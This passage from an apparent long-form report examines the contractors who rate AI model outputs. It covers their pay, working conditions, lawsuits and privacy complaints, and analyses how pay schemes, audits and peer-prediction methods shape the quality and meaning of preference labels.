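| Mercor | Mercor | About 30,000 people a week | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google; earlier Meta | Mostly professionals, some general labour |
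| GlobalLogic | None known | Almost 2,000 raters in 2025 | Google | US generalists and "super raters" |

### Countries, education and pay

OpenAI surveyed the contractors who trained InstructGPT and published the results. Of the 19 who answered, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Nearly three quarters were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. So even in 2022, the typical rater for a frontier model was probably a young graduate, often from a low-wage country.

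The best-known case from that period is in Kenya, where OpenAI paid the outsourcing company Sama to have workers label text, some of it describing sexual abuse and violence, for a filter that would detect such material. Billy Perrigo reported in Time in January 2023 that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts with Sama specified $12.50. Sama said that the $12.50 also covered overheads and supervisors, and that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 after tax. These workers sorted harmful text and did not choose between chatbot answers, so their pay is poor evidence of what preference raters earned at the time. Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama told its creditors in November 2026 that it was liquidating and blamed lawsuits.

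Most data work still happens in poorer countries. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report from the German development agency GIZ, finds that workers who do labelling, transcription and content moderation are concentrated in the Global South, where youth unemployment is high and regulation is weak. The news agency AFP reported research by the sociologist Antonio Casilli, who found that labellers are generally between 18 and 30 and earn little for their level of education. According to AFP, the work is spreading to America and Europe, where pay is much higher, because more capable models need people with greater knowledge of mathematics, chemistry or less common languages.

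Advertised rates for these specialists are high. In November 2025, according to Slashdot, Mercor's listings ranged from $20 to $185 an hour and Surge's went up to $1,000. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (October 2026) gives rates of $150 an hour "and beyond". The Guardian reported much lower pay at GlobalLogic in 2025, where generalist raters started at $16 an hour and super raters at $21.

It is hard to judge income from an hourly rate when the hours are uncertain. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* cites a Bloomberg report that Mercor pays its contractors more than $2 million a day. If it pays that every day of the week to 30,000 people, the average is about $470 each a week, or a little over ten hours at the $45 rate that attracted Katya. The payment and headcount figures may come from different months, and the average combines people who did one task with people who worked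 full time. Still, the figures suggest that Mercor is a side job for the typical contractor. Some earn much more, including a playwright who told Dzieza that he made $10,000 a month.

The largest survey of American data workers found lower pay. AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology and work, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. People who answer a union's survey may not be typical, and the sample covers many kinds of data work.

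The rate can also fall during a job. Lindsay, a graphic designer in her fifties, was one of 5,000 people tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. In November 2025 Mercor ended the project, citing "scope changes", and invited her to a new one called Nova, which offered the same work at $16 an hour. That was below the minimum wage in California and several other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively recruit in those states, but that people already on the project could continue at the lower rate. Thousands of people joined anyway. Unpaid time also lowers the effective rate. Chris, for example, worked some hours with the tracking software switched off because he was afraid of exceeding the time limit.

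### Meta's stake, the breach and the lawsuits

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Scale's other clients were now buying data from a company nearly half owned by a competitor, and a vendor's instructions to raters show what its clients are trying to improve. Google and OpenAI moved away from Scale, and rivals such as Mercor grew quickly. Investors valued Mercor at $2 billion in February 2025 and $10 billion in October, though demand for expert raters was rising anyway.

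Attackers breached Mercor in the spring of 2026 by putting malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source program that many companies use to connect to AI models. The Next Web (2026), drawing on court filings and the hackers' own claims, reported that they took about four terabytes of data. Some three terabytes were recorded video interviews and identity documents, and the rest included Mercor's source code and a user database. The stolen data may have included the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. Mercor confirmed the breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" that the attack had affected.

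Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to a Wired report cited in TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Contractors filed at least seven class actions within weeks, according to Bindley's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* (2026). Other large clients seem to have stayed, since Dina still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers in July.

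An older group of lawsuits challenges the vendors' treatment of raters as independent contractors, who have no right to overtime, paid leave or unemployment benefits. By March 2026, according to Dzieza, workers had filed three class actions over this against Mercor in six months, after similar suits against Surge and against Scale, which was settling. The plaintiffs argue that the vendors exert "extraordinary control" over people who are supposed to be running their own businesses, and train them for work that exists only on the vendor's platform, so they can't sell it elsewhere. According to one suit, a man accepted a project and then found that he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts or risk deactivation.

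Mercor replied to Dzieza that the work is project-based and can end at any time, which addresses the raters' job security more than the question of control. If the plaintiffs win, vendors would have to pay for more of the time they keep people waiting. Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor, sees a limit to what American courts can do. He says Uber drivers have to be in the city where they drive, but a data company can move the work to wherever people accept lower pay.

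On 27 October 2026, noyb, working with the research group DiPLab and two other organisations, filed five complaints against Scale under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. It filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. The complaints concern software that monitors people while they work on Outlier. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, gives the number of trackers as up to 19, some of which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that someone could rebuild one of these recordings into a video of the whole work session.

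The Dutch complaint, among the more specific, relies on a capture of one worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026, which showed connections to Google, LinkedIn and several analytics companies. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that noyb also found tracking code from TikTok and Facebook. Workers must give identity documents and face video to a verification company, Persona, which the complainants say repeats these checks without explanation.

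Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the company says that it discloses its practices, that contributors consent to them, and that it needs the tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential projects and pay people accurately. Some projects also use a program that contributors switch on themselves to record time and screen activity.

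The case may depend on that consent. Under the GDPR, consent counts only if a person can refuse without suffering for it, and noyb says that workers have to pass the biometric check to earn money. Scale could instead argue that some of the checks are necessary because it sells human judgment and some raters use chatbots to do the work. That would be easier to argue for an identity check than for an advertising tracker. No regulator has ruled on the allegations yet.

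### What developers disclose

Developers publish very little about their raters or the companies that supply them. The 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 says that Anthropic works only with platforms that believe in "providing fair and ethical compensation to workers" and follow its standards for their wellbeing. The card doesn't name the platforms or give the workers' countries or pay. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 mentions raters only in a list of data sources, which includes information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". OpenAI published more in 2022, when it described how it hired its contractors and gave the nationality, age and education of the nineteen who answered its survey.

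The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on what they disclose. Its first edition, in October 2023, included seven questions about data labour, such as where the workers are, what they earn and what protections they have. The ten developers assessed earned 17% of the available points on those questions. In the December 2025 edition, the average score across all topics fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The researchers changed the questions between editions, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test.

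The companies themselves have confirmed some of the facts about raters. Meta announced its investment in Scale, Mercor admitted the breach, and Scale's privacy policy describes its collection of selfies and identity documents. The figures for workforce size come from the vendors' marketing or, in Outlier's case, from an opponent's estimate.

Most client lists come from journalism, as do the reports of cancelled projects and pay cuts, although Mercor's spokesperson accepted that projects stop without much warning. The claim about 40,000 people's personal data comes from court filings and criminals. Information about raters' countries, education and income comes from surveys and interviews, usually with workers whom a union, a campaign group or a reporter could reach. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* is one of the broadest of these studies, with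 more than 50 interviews on four continents, which required contacting over 200 people.

None of these sources connects particular raters to a particular model. A developer could in principle find out from its vendors which countries and professions its labels came from, but an outsider can't yet do this for Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini.

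## Pay rates, time limits and audits

Raters soon learn which answers earn money and which get them removed from a project. Vendors steer them with payment rules, time limits and checks, many of which come from factories and call centres. None of these methods rewards good judgment directly, because vendors can't observe it.

### What each device rewards

Under a piece rate, a vendor pays a fixed sum for each finished task. This rewards speed, since a rater who halves the time per task doubles their hourly income. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, pays this way and lets clients reject finished work. According to *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015), when a client rejects a submission, the worker receives no pay for it and a lower approval rating, which serves as a reputation score.

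Hourly pay gives raters less reason to hurry, so vendors add time limits. In the survey of American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for their tasks. A rater for the vendor Telus said the company paid only for the estimated time, so someone who spent ten minutes on a video with a five-minute estimate was paid for five. For anyone who runs over, this in effect turns hourly pay into a piece rate. Another Telus rater reported earning $14 an hour, which would fall to $7 for tasks that took twice the estimated time.

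Some time limits are harsher. A former Outlier rater described tasks that expired after an hour, with no pay for anyone who ran over. In another job, raters had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if they couldn't. This rule rewards raters for finding an easy failure quickly and leaves them unpaid when the model behaves well.

A quota sets the number of tasks that a rater has to finish, sometimes before earning anything. It rewards reaching that number but not exceeding it. Some managers set no number and ask for more. Accenture staff who wrote sample answers for Google's chatbot Bard had to file as many as possible each day, according to Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*. They might write a Shakespearean poem about dragons one day and debug code another.

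Raters usually have to pass a qualification test before they start work, and 53% of the survey's respondents said they weren't paid for testing. A test rewards careful work at the one time when raters know someone is checking. It also favours people who can afford unpaid hours, and passing doesn't guarantee any work.

Gold items reward a rater for matching the preset answers. A consensus check gives the same item to several raters and marks down anyone who disagrees with the majority, so it rewards guessing what the others will say. A reviewer's score rewards agreement with that reviewer's reading of the guidelines, even though the reviewer may know less than the rater. A former Outlier rater with business expertise said that a reviewer without it had marked down their answer, and that managers discouraged appeals and told raters to raise their average by doing more good tasks.

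All the other checks matter because raters can be removed. In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those got no pay during the suspension. Only 14% said their employer had made the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said the platform keeps its reasons for suspensions quiet to avoid helping scammers. But honest raters who can't tell which labels caused a suspension have a reason to avoid unusual ones.

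### Minutes per judgment

OpenAI hired 56 contractors to help train WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021). It paid them by the hour, after a paid trial of a few hours in which researchers checked their work by hand. Comparing two answers took about ten minutes on average. The rater read both answers and their references, rated the references for trustworthiness, could mark each claim as supported or unsupported, and then gave a verdict. At that pace, the project's roughly 21,500 comparisons took about 3,600 hours.

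Training used only the final verdict and merged "much better" with "better", so the other steps affected the model only if they improved that verdict. The team knew that labelling tasks are conventionally supposed to be quick and repeatable, but didn't see an easy way to split up the work. In its surveys, the vast majority of contractors said they enjoyed the task and felt fairly paid, though a significant minority found it repetitive.

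Google's raters described very different conditions in 2023. Alba spoke to six people who worked for Google through contractors such as Appen and Accenture, and saw documents that set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* summarises Insider's reporting that raters had between 60 seconds and several minutes to choose the better of two answers. One rater described the problem as "Three hours of research to complete a 60-second task".

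Appen paid its Google raters between $14 and $14.50 an hour and limited them to 29 hours a week, according to KQED. Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater, warned Congress that the pace of reviewing could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". He also said that an automated system flagged people who took too long, which Google disputed. Google added that some raters were judging tone or presentation instead of accuracy.

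The guidelines required less checking than WebGPT's raters performed. Raters could use what they already knew or a quick web search to look for misleading content, and when judging helpfulness they were told, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". WebGPT's raters didn't have to do outside research either, but they had references in front of them. A short time limit probably does less harm when the evidence comes with the answer.

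By 2025, much of the reporting on Google's raters was about GlobalLogic. A worker at Digitive, which supplies staff to GlobalLogic, described fact-checking all day with five minutes for each task. Another recalled a manager telling raters to get their times down or lose the project. Fraizer (2025) reports in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that GlobalLogic's content moderators must maintain 97% accuracy and may not ask each other too many questions.

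GlobalLogic also banned the use of its social channels during working hours, two weeks after union members had used them to circulate a survey about pay. One of those members, Ricardo Levario, a former teacher and one of the original super raters, lost his job in February 2025. He told Fortune (2025) that workers who asked for better conditions faced intimidation or dismissal. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer, and Google again said it was not the employer. Whatever their purpose, the restrictions made it harder for raters to discuss difficult cases with colleagues.

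AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google used to encourage raters to pass specialised material to someone with more expertise, but in late 2024 told them to rate the parts they understood instead.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested the questions for their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* on union members, then posted the survey on social media and in worker networks between April and July 2025. The 160 respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. According to the survey form, the results would support organisations working "to build worker power", so dissatisfied people had more reason to answer. Some of the published percentages also conflict. In the summary, 87% of respondents regularly get tasks they lack training for, but the detailed answers add up to 83%, even including people who said this happens only sometimes.

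More than half of the respondents whose tasks had estimated times said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. Over 60% skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason at least occasionally, and a third did so frequently every week. The skipped tasks may then go to raters willing to judge them faster, in which case the most demanding items would tend to get the quickest labels. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. At the survey's median pay, three unpaid hours a week cut the hourly rate from $15 to $13.59, and eight cut it to $11.76.

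| Setting | Task | Time | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and Atari experiments, 2017 | Compare two clips of one to two seconds | 3 to 5 seconds | Average |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Compare two answers with references | About 10 minutes | Average |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Research and write an answer | About 15 minutes | Average |
| Google raters, 2023, from Search Engine Land | Pick the better of two chatbot answers | 60 seconds to several minutes | Limit |
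| Google raters, 2023, from Alba | Audit an answer | As little as 3 minutes | Limit |
| Digitive, 2025, from AWU-CWA and TechEquity | Check facts | 5 minutes | Limit |
| Telus, 2025, from AWU-CWA and TechEquity | Check a video, possibly hours long, for rule-breaking | 5 minutes | Paid time |
| Outlier, 2025, from AWU-CWA and TechEquity | Read, grade and comment on an essay-length text | 5 minutes | Expected average |

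The table's averages are times taken, so they are not directly comparable with the limits, because a rater may finish an easy task well within a limit. WebGPT's average is still at least twice the limits that workers at Google's suppliers described, and Christiano's Hugh had a few hours for each action.

### Paying for what the vendor can measure

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher may then neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

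A rater might divide effort in the same way between getting through tasks quickly, t₁, and thinking about the difficult ones, t₂. The vendor can count finished tasks but can't observe thought, so it pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of b for each unit of t₁. If both kinds of effort are equally tiring, the rater's cost C depends only on the total, and the rater chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximize

b·t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

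With any bonus for speed, the rater earns more for the same effort by moving an hour from thinking to speed, so thinking time, t₂, falls to zero. Without a bonus, the rater has no reason to favour either. Holmström and Milgrom assumed that people will do a certain amount of work for a flat wage and divide it as the employer asks. If the employer needs both kinds of effort, the best contract may therefore contain no bonus, even though one kind is easy to measure. When the two kinds of effort aren't perfect substitutes, a bonus for speed reduces thinking without eliminating it.

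WebGPT's contractors had roughly this contract, because OpenAI paid them by the hour instead of by the task. A vendor with hundreds of thousands of accounts can't count on the same goodwill. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Reddit user who had earned almost $2,000 on Outlier and was surprised by how many people tried to cheat and then complained about losing access. Flat pay without checks would suit those people best. The alternative is to measure the neglected part of the work by auditing a sample.

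### A five-dollar task

An invented example shows how severe an audit has to be before careful work pays. A task pays $5. Careful work takes 20 minutes and quick work takes 8, so in an hour a rater can finish three tasks carefully or seven and a half quickly. A reviewer audits one task in ten and rejects 15% of careful work and 30% of quick work. R is what a rejection costs the rater in total, including the lost fee, a lower score and a greater risk of removal. A careful task has a 1.5% chance of ending in rejection and a quick one has a 3% chance, so hourly earnings are

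careful: 3 × (5 − 0.015R) = 15 − 0.045R

quick: 7.5 × (5 − 0.03R) = 37.50 − 0.225R

These are equal when R is 22.50 / 0.18, or $125, which is the fee for 25 tasks. Careful work pays better only if a rejection costs the rater more than that, which could happen on a long project. If one rejection in ten led to removal, and the rest of the project was worth $1,250 to the rater, the risk of removal alone would cost an average of $125 per rejection. A rater who expects the project to end within days, as Katya's first project at Mercor did, has much less to lose. Auditing two tasks in ten would halve the threshold to $62.50, but the vendor would have to pay for twice as much reviewing.

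If reviewers reject 35% of careful work because careful raters often depart from the answer the reviewer expects, careful work earns 15 − 0.105R an hour. The penalty at which careful and quick work earn the same then rises to $187.50, where both lose $4.69 an hour. Careful work stops earning money when the penalty reaches about $143, and quick work when it reaches about $167. Heavier penalties and more frequent audits can't fix this, because at any positive wage careful work can pay better than quick work only if reviewers reject a smaller share of it.

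Reviewers could plausibly judge careful raters more harshly than less careful ones. Google's 2023 guidelines, which Alba describes, included a sample answer to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?" that dated his film "Moonwalker" to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines called the error minor in context. A rater who never noticed it would have given the expected rating, while one who took the time to find it and marked the answer down heavily would not have.

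A third option is for a rater to learn the reviewers' habits and spend 10 minutes on each task working out which verdict they expect. If only 5% of this rater's audited work is rejected, the rater earns 30 − 0.03R an hour.

| Cost of a rejection | Careful, 15% rejected | Careful, 35% rejected | Quick, 30% rejected | Predicting the reviewer, 5% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $15.00 | $15.00 | $37.50 | $30.00 |
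| $50 | $12.75 | $9.75 | $26.25 | $28.50 |
| $125 | $9.38 | $1.88 | $9.38 | $26.25 |
| $187.50 | $6.56 | −$4.69 | −$4.69 | $24.38 |

Raters who predict the reviewer's verdict earn more than those who work quickly once a rejection costs about $38, and more than those who work carefully at any penalty. An audit therefore rewards guessing the verdict correctly rather than care itself, and a correct guess reflects good judgment only where the reviewer judges well.

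### Rewarding honest answers without an answer key

A vendor could avoid relying on one reviewer by checking labels against the truth or their effect on the model, but it usually can't do either for preferences. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that raters may legitimately disagree, and that a finished model's performance is a delayed and noisy sign of how hard any one rater tried.

Another option is to compare raters with each other, but paying them to agree can reward them for not reading. Suppose two raters each pick the better answer 80% of the time when they read carefully, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time. If both always click the first answer without reading, they agree 100% of the time and earn more, even though the first answer is better only half the time.

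Economists and computer scientists have designed payment schemes, called peer prediction, that avoid this problem. In a version that Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published in 2013, each rater labels several items, some of which a partner also labels. The rater earns a point for agreeing with the partner on a shared item and loses a point if their label on one item matches the partner's label on an unrelated item. Agreement on unrelated items can come only from habit or chance, so the deduction removes the reward for agreeing that way.

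In the example, careful raters agree on shared items 68% of the time and on unrelated items 50% of the time, so each earns an average of 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 points. If both always click the first answer, they agree on everything and earn 1 − 1 = 0. If either clicks at random, both average 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The vendor can calculate these scores without knowing which answer was better. A rater whose partner is careful does best by being careful too, provided that the points are worth enough to make up for the extra time.

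The scheme can reward raters for reaching the same answer even if neither reads carefully. Suppose both raters choose the longer answer, which comes first half the time. They agree on every shared item and on half of the unrelated ones, so each earns 0.5 points, almost three times as much as when both read carefully. This can happen without collusion if each notices that longer answers tend to do well. If only one rater picks by length and the longer answer is better 60% of the time, that rater agrees with a careful partner on 56% of shared items and earns 0.06 points. Either method can therefore persist once both raters use it, but picking by length earns more. To counter this, a vendor could mix in gold items whose shorter answer is clearly better.

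### Evidence that pay and checks improve work

Early experiments on these incentives had discouraging results. Mason and Watts found in 2009 that higher pay on Mechanical Turk led workers to do more tasks but not to do them better. Better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the others. However, paying by quota produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

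*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, by Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen, tested fourteen ways of motivating Mechanical Turk workers. According to *Epistemic Crowdsourcing*, a set of slides on the work, these included warnings that someone would review the answers, appeals to do the right thing, bonuses for accuracy and penalties for disagreeing with others. The two best were a penalty for disagreement and the Bayesian Truth Serum, a relative of peer prediction. The Bayesian Truth Serum asks people for their own answer and a forecast of others' answers, then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than forecast. *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work*, the researchers' 2011 summary in Boing Boing, says that each of the two added almost half a correct answer to the control group's average of 2.08, while social and psychological incentives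 had no measurable effect. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* concludes that workers did best when their pay depended on anticipating their peers' answers. The consensus check worked as intended because the questions had correct answers.

Ho and colleagues thought that small bonuses explained some of the weak results, since Shaw's team had offered only 3 cents on a base of 30. In their main experiment, 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers proofread articles in which the researchers had planted 20 spelling errors. Everyone earned 50 cents, and some workers could earn another dollar by finding 75% of the errors that other workers found. Those offered this bonus caught an average of 1.3 more errors than those with no bonus. Paying everyone the extra dollar worked equally well but cost $1.50 a person instead of 97 cents. In a second experiment, bonuses of about 5 cents had little or no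 effect. Requiring workers to find 100% of the errors that others found brought no clear gain either, perhaps because some workers gave up.

Ho and colleagues also told some workers that finding a single error would be enough to get paid. Among those with no bonus, this guarantee reduced the number of errors found by 1.5 on average. So workers normally seem to put in extra effort because they fear rejection, even when nobody has told them the standard. This is evidence in favour of audits, and it may also explain the conflict with Mason and Watts. Workers in that earlier study may have already known how much they had to do, in which case higher pay would not have led them to take extra care to avoid rejection.

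The bonuses improved results in a spot-the-difference game, in which workers who spent longer also did better. They had little or no effect on transcribing handwriting, where workers already got about 95% of the words right, or on transcribing heavily accented speech, where they got only about 75% right and extra time didn't help. Ho and colleagues concluded that bonuses work only if extra effort can improve the result. They advised clients to run a small pilot at fixed pay and plot the time each worker spends against the quality of the work. By this standard, a bonus might get a rater to read both answers to a legal question, but it wouldn't help a rater who doesn't know enough law to judge them.

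Liu and colleagues brought these ideas to preference labels. Their model adds a measure of a rater's commitment, θ, to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−θ(r_A − r_B)))

At θ = 1 the rater follows the scores as before, and at θ = 0 the rater guesses. For the two goldfish poems, whose scores differed by 0.8, cutting θ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of choosing the first from 69% to 60%. The company can't see θ, so it estimates θ from the rater's answers to gold items and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough.

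Adding gold items makes a test more precise, but strategic raters respond by cutting their effort until they only just pass, which makes the result uncertain again. Liu and colleagues proved that the uncertainty then falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items. Going from 10 items to 100 reduces it by a factor of about four and a half. If raters never changed their effort, the uncertainty would shrink exponentially as the company added items.

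They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold items, with clear answers and the same format as ordinary items. In an experiment with 90 raters, they compared gold items with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. The gap in accuracy on the remaining questions between raters who passed every check and those who failed at least one was larger with gold items. This shows that gold items can identify better raters, but the experiment did not test whether a bonus makes raters more careful.

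Liu and colleagues looked for pairs with clear answers by running an existing reward model and keeping the pairs it was most certain about. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model matched the human labels on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most certain. They also suggest having experts screen the final set. These items are easy by design, so they can catch a rater who isn't reading, but they don't measure how well a careful rater handles close calls. Measuring that would require a standard for close calls, and a preference dataset only has the labels of earlier raters.

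## Whose judgment a label records

A vendor that wants to test raters on close calls has to decide whose answer is right, which could be the rater's, the reviewer's, the developer's or the public's. Coyne argues that developers rarely make this choice explicit, although it should shape every stage of collecting labels.

A rater compares two answers to a smoker with emphysema, a disease that destroys the air sacs in the lungs, who has asked a chatbot whether his lungs will heal if he quits. The first reads, "No. The damage is permanent. Quitting will slow it down, so quit now." The second opens with sympathy, says everyone's lungs are different, describes the benefits of quitting and suggests he talk to his doctor. The rater prefers the first answer because they think a patient deserves a straight reply, but the developer's guidelines require raters to mark down medical answers that lack warmth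 or don't send the user to a doctor.

### Three accounts of what a rater does

On the simplest account, which Coyne calls extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, so the correct label is the one the designers would have given. Here that is presumably the gentle answer, and a rater who chooses the blunt one has made a mistake, however good their reasons. The designers may overrule any label and even their own guidelines. If the policy team reads both answers and finds the blunt one better, then the blunt one is correct and the guidelines described the team's view inaccurately.

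On the evidence account, a label gives the designers a reason to believe something, sometimes about a fact. Emphysema causes permanent damage, so the label of a rater who knows this is evidence that the blunt answer is accurate and that the line about everyone's lungs being different could mislead. Designers who ignored such evidence would be irrational. In other cases the label is evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether patients would find the blunt answer cruel. Whether the rater likes the answer then counts as one reply to an opinion poll, and the correct label is a percentage.

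On the authority account, raters settle which answer is correct because of who they are, much as legislators settle the law. A single contractor has no such authority. Coyne thinks a group could acquire it if its members were a random or representative sample of the public and the company agreed to follow their decisions. Any reasonable answer the group chose would then be correct, and the policy team would have to accept it.

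One objection is that raters can't have authority over the company that sets their tasks, because they answer to it. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and give them power over the government itself. But such agencies usually have some legal protection against dismissal, while a vendor can remove a rater at any time.

### Six votes to four

Suppose ten raters judge the emphysema pair and six choose the blunt answer. A developer that wants raters to apply its own judgment, and prefers the gentle answer, can treat the six as mistaken and retrain or drop them. A developer that wants to know the medical facts should give more weight to any lung specialists among the ten. For a developer studying public opinion, the result is the split between the raters. If the raters have the authority to decide which answer is better, the majority wins by default, though fairness may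 require giving some groups extra weight.

| Account | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them | Correct label for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who predict the designers well | Which answer best fits company policy? | Gold items from the designers, or agreement | One winner | The designers' choice, presumably gentle |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement | Usually one winner | Blunt, if the gentle answer misleads |
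| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Would most people find this too harsh? | Neither gold items nor agreement | Keep the proportions | 60% blunt |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to reply like this? | Neither gold items nor agreement | Majority rule by default | Whatever the group decides |

How a developer combines the votes changes what the reward model learns. If the developer puts all ten labels into the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the logarithm of 6/4, or 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% chance that a rater prefers the blunt answer. If the developer takes a majority vote first, the model trains on a single win for the blunt answer. A larger gap always fits a single win better, so only the rest of the training data keeps the gap from growing. Majority voting suits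 a developer who thinks there is one right answer and the four dissenting votes are noise, but it hides the disagreement in a divided public.

Keeping all ten labels solves only part of the problem. Reinforcement learning pushes the language model toward whichever answer scores higher, so with enough training nearly everyone with emphysema gets the blunt reply, including the four in ten who would rather not get it. Coyne calls this kind of failure to take account of a minority "majoritarian collapse."

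The accounts also can't always be combined. A company can't claim that its raters represent the public if it has removed the ones who disagree with it. Extension and evidence usually conflict because they hold the rater to different standards. Coyne allows one exception, when the designers want to follow something other than their own opinions. If the policy team wants whatever lung patients find most useful, it should hire raters who can judge that, even if they are poor at predicting the policy team's own judgments.

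Coyne mainly recommends splitting a judgment into parts and collecting each part in the way that suits it. Doctors could say whether each emphysema answer is accurate, and the company could decide on the tone, since its chatbot's style is largely its own business. He would let a community's views determine what counts as offensive, and would let representatives of the public decide political controversies. Someone still has to decide how much accuracy should count relative to tone. Coyne admits that this is an open question, and points out that a single overall label already contains some weighting of the two. A rater's click does too, even if neither the rater nor the developer has thought about the weights.

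### Prescriptive and descriptive labels

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, drew a related distinction for people who label text. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one belief set out in the guidelines, while in descriptive annotation they report their own beliefs. A social media company that wants software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, and a researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones. Röttger and his co-authors considered neither approach superior, but they objected to datasets whose creators had not chosen between them, because such labels neither apply one view consistently nor show how views differ.

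In one experiment, sixty people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Twenty of them answered whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and they agreed with one another 74% of the time. Another twenty followed detailed guidelines and agreed 94% of the time. The remaining twenty had only a short definition of hate speech, and they agreed no more often than the people giving personal opinions. Raters given only a definition therefore seem to rely on their own views. Many instructions to AI raters contain little more than a definition of "helpful" or "harmless", so the resulting labels may largely record the raters' own views, whatever the developer intended.

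Prescriptive annotation resembles extension, but the guidelines can express anyone's beliefs. If a patients' association wrote the rules for talking about lung disease, raters who followed them would be annotating prescriptively without extending the developer's judgment. Descriptive annotation resembles evidence about opinion, and it is expensive to do well. Röttger and colleagues cite a project that collected toxicity judgments from 641 people, but only for 15 examples. Having that many people rate each of InstructGPT's 33,000 comparison prompts would have required more than 21 million tasks.

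Written rules never cover every case, so even prescriptive raters sometimes fall back on their own judgment, and the label doesn't show when they did. *Let Guidelines Guide You*, a 2024 paper on annotation methods, points out that raters usually don't record which guideline they followed for each label. A rater might click the gentle emphysema answer because of the rule about warmth, because of the rule about doctors, or because they liked it. If raters recorded this, a developer that later dropped the warmth rule could find the labels that depended on it. Otherwise it has to collect new labels or keep using the old ones.

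### Two companies in 2022

OpenAI's InstructGPT is Coyne's leading example of extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to the labelers' preferences, but also to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to OpenAI's. They chose labelers on that basis. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using 75% agreement as a soft cutoff on both tests. They also scored each candidate's replies to delicate prompts, looking for an average of 6 out of 7, and asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitivities they could recognise.

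Earlier OpenAI projects worked similarly. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, explained the task to Scale AI with instructions and about 100 comparisons of their own. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that the majority vote of three raters matched the researchers' view somewhat more often than a single rater did. A majority vote helps extend the researchers' judgment when it has that effect.

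If raters stand in for the researchers, their backgrounds matter only to the extent that they affect how well the raters predict the researchers' judgments. InstructGPT's small team of raters could do this well, but it would be a poor sample of the people who use the model.

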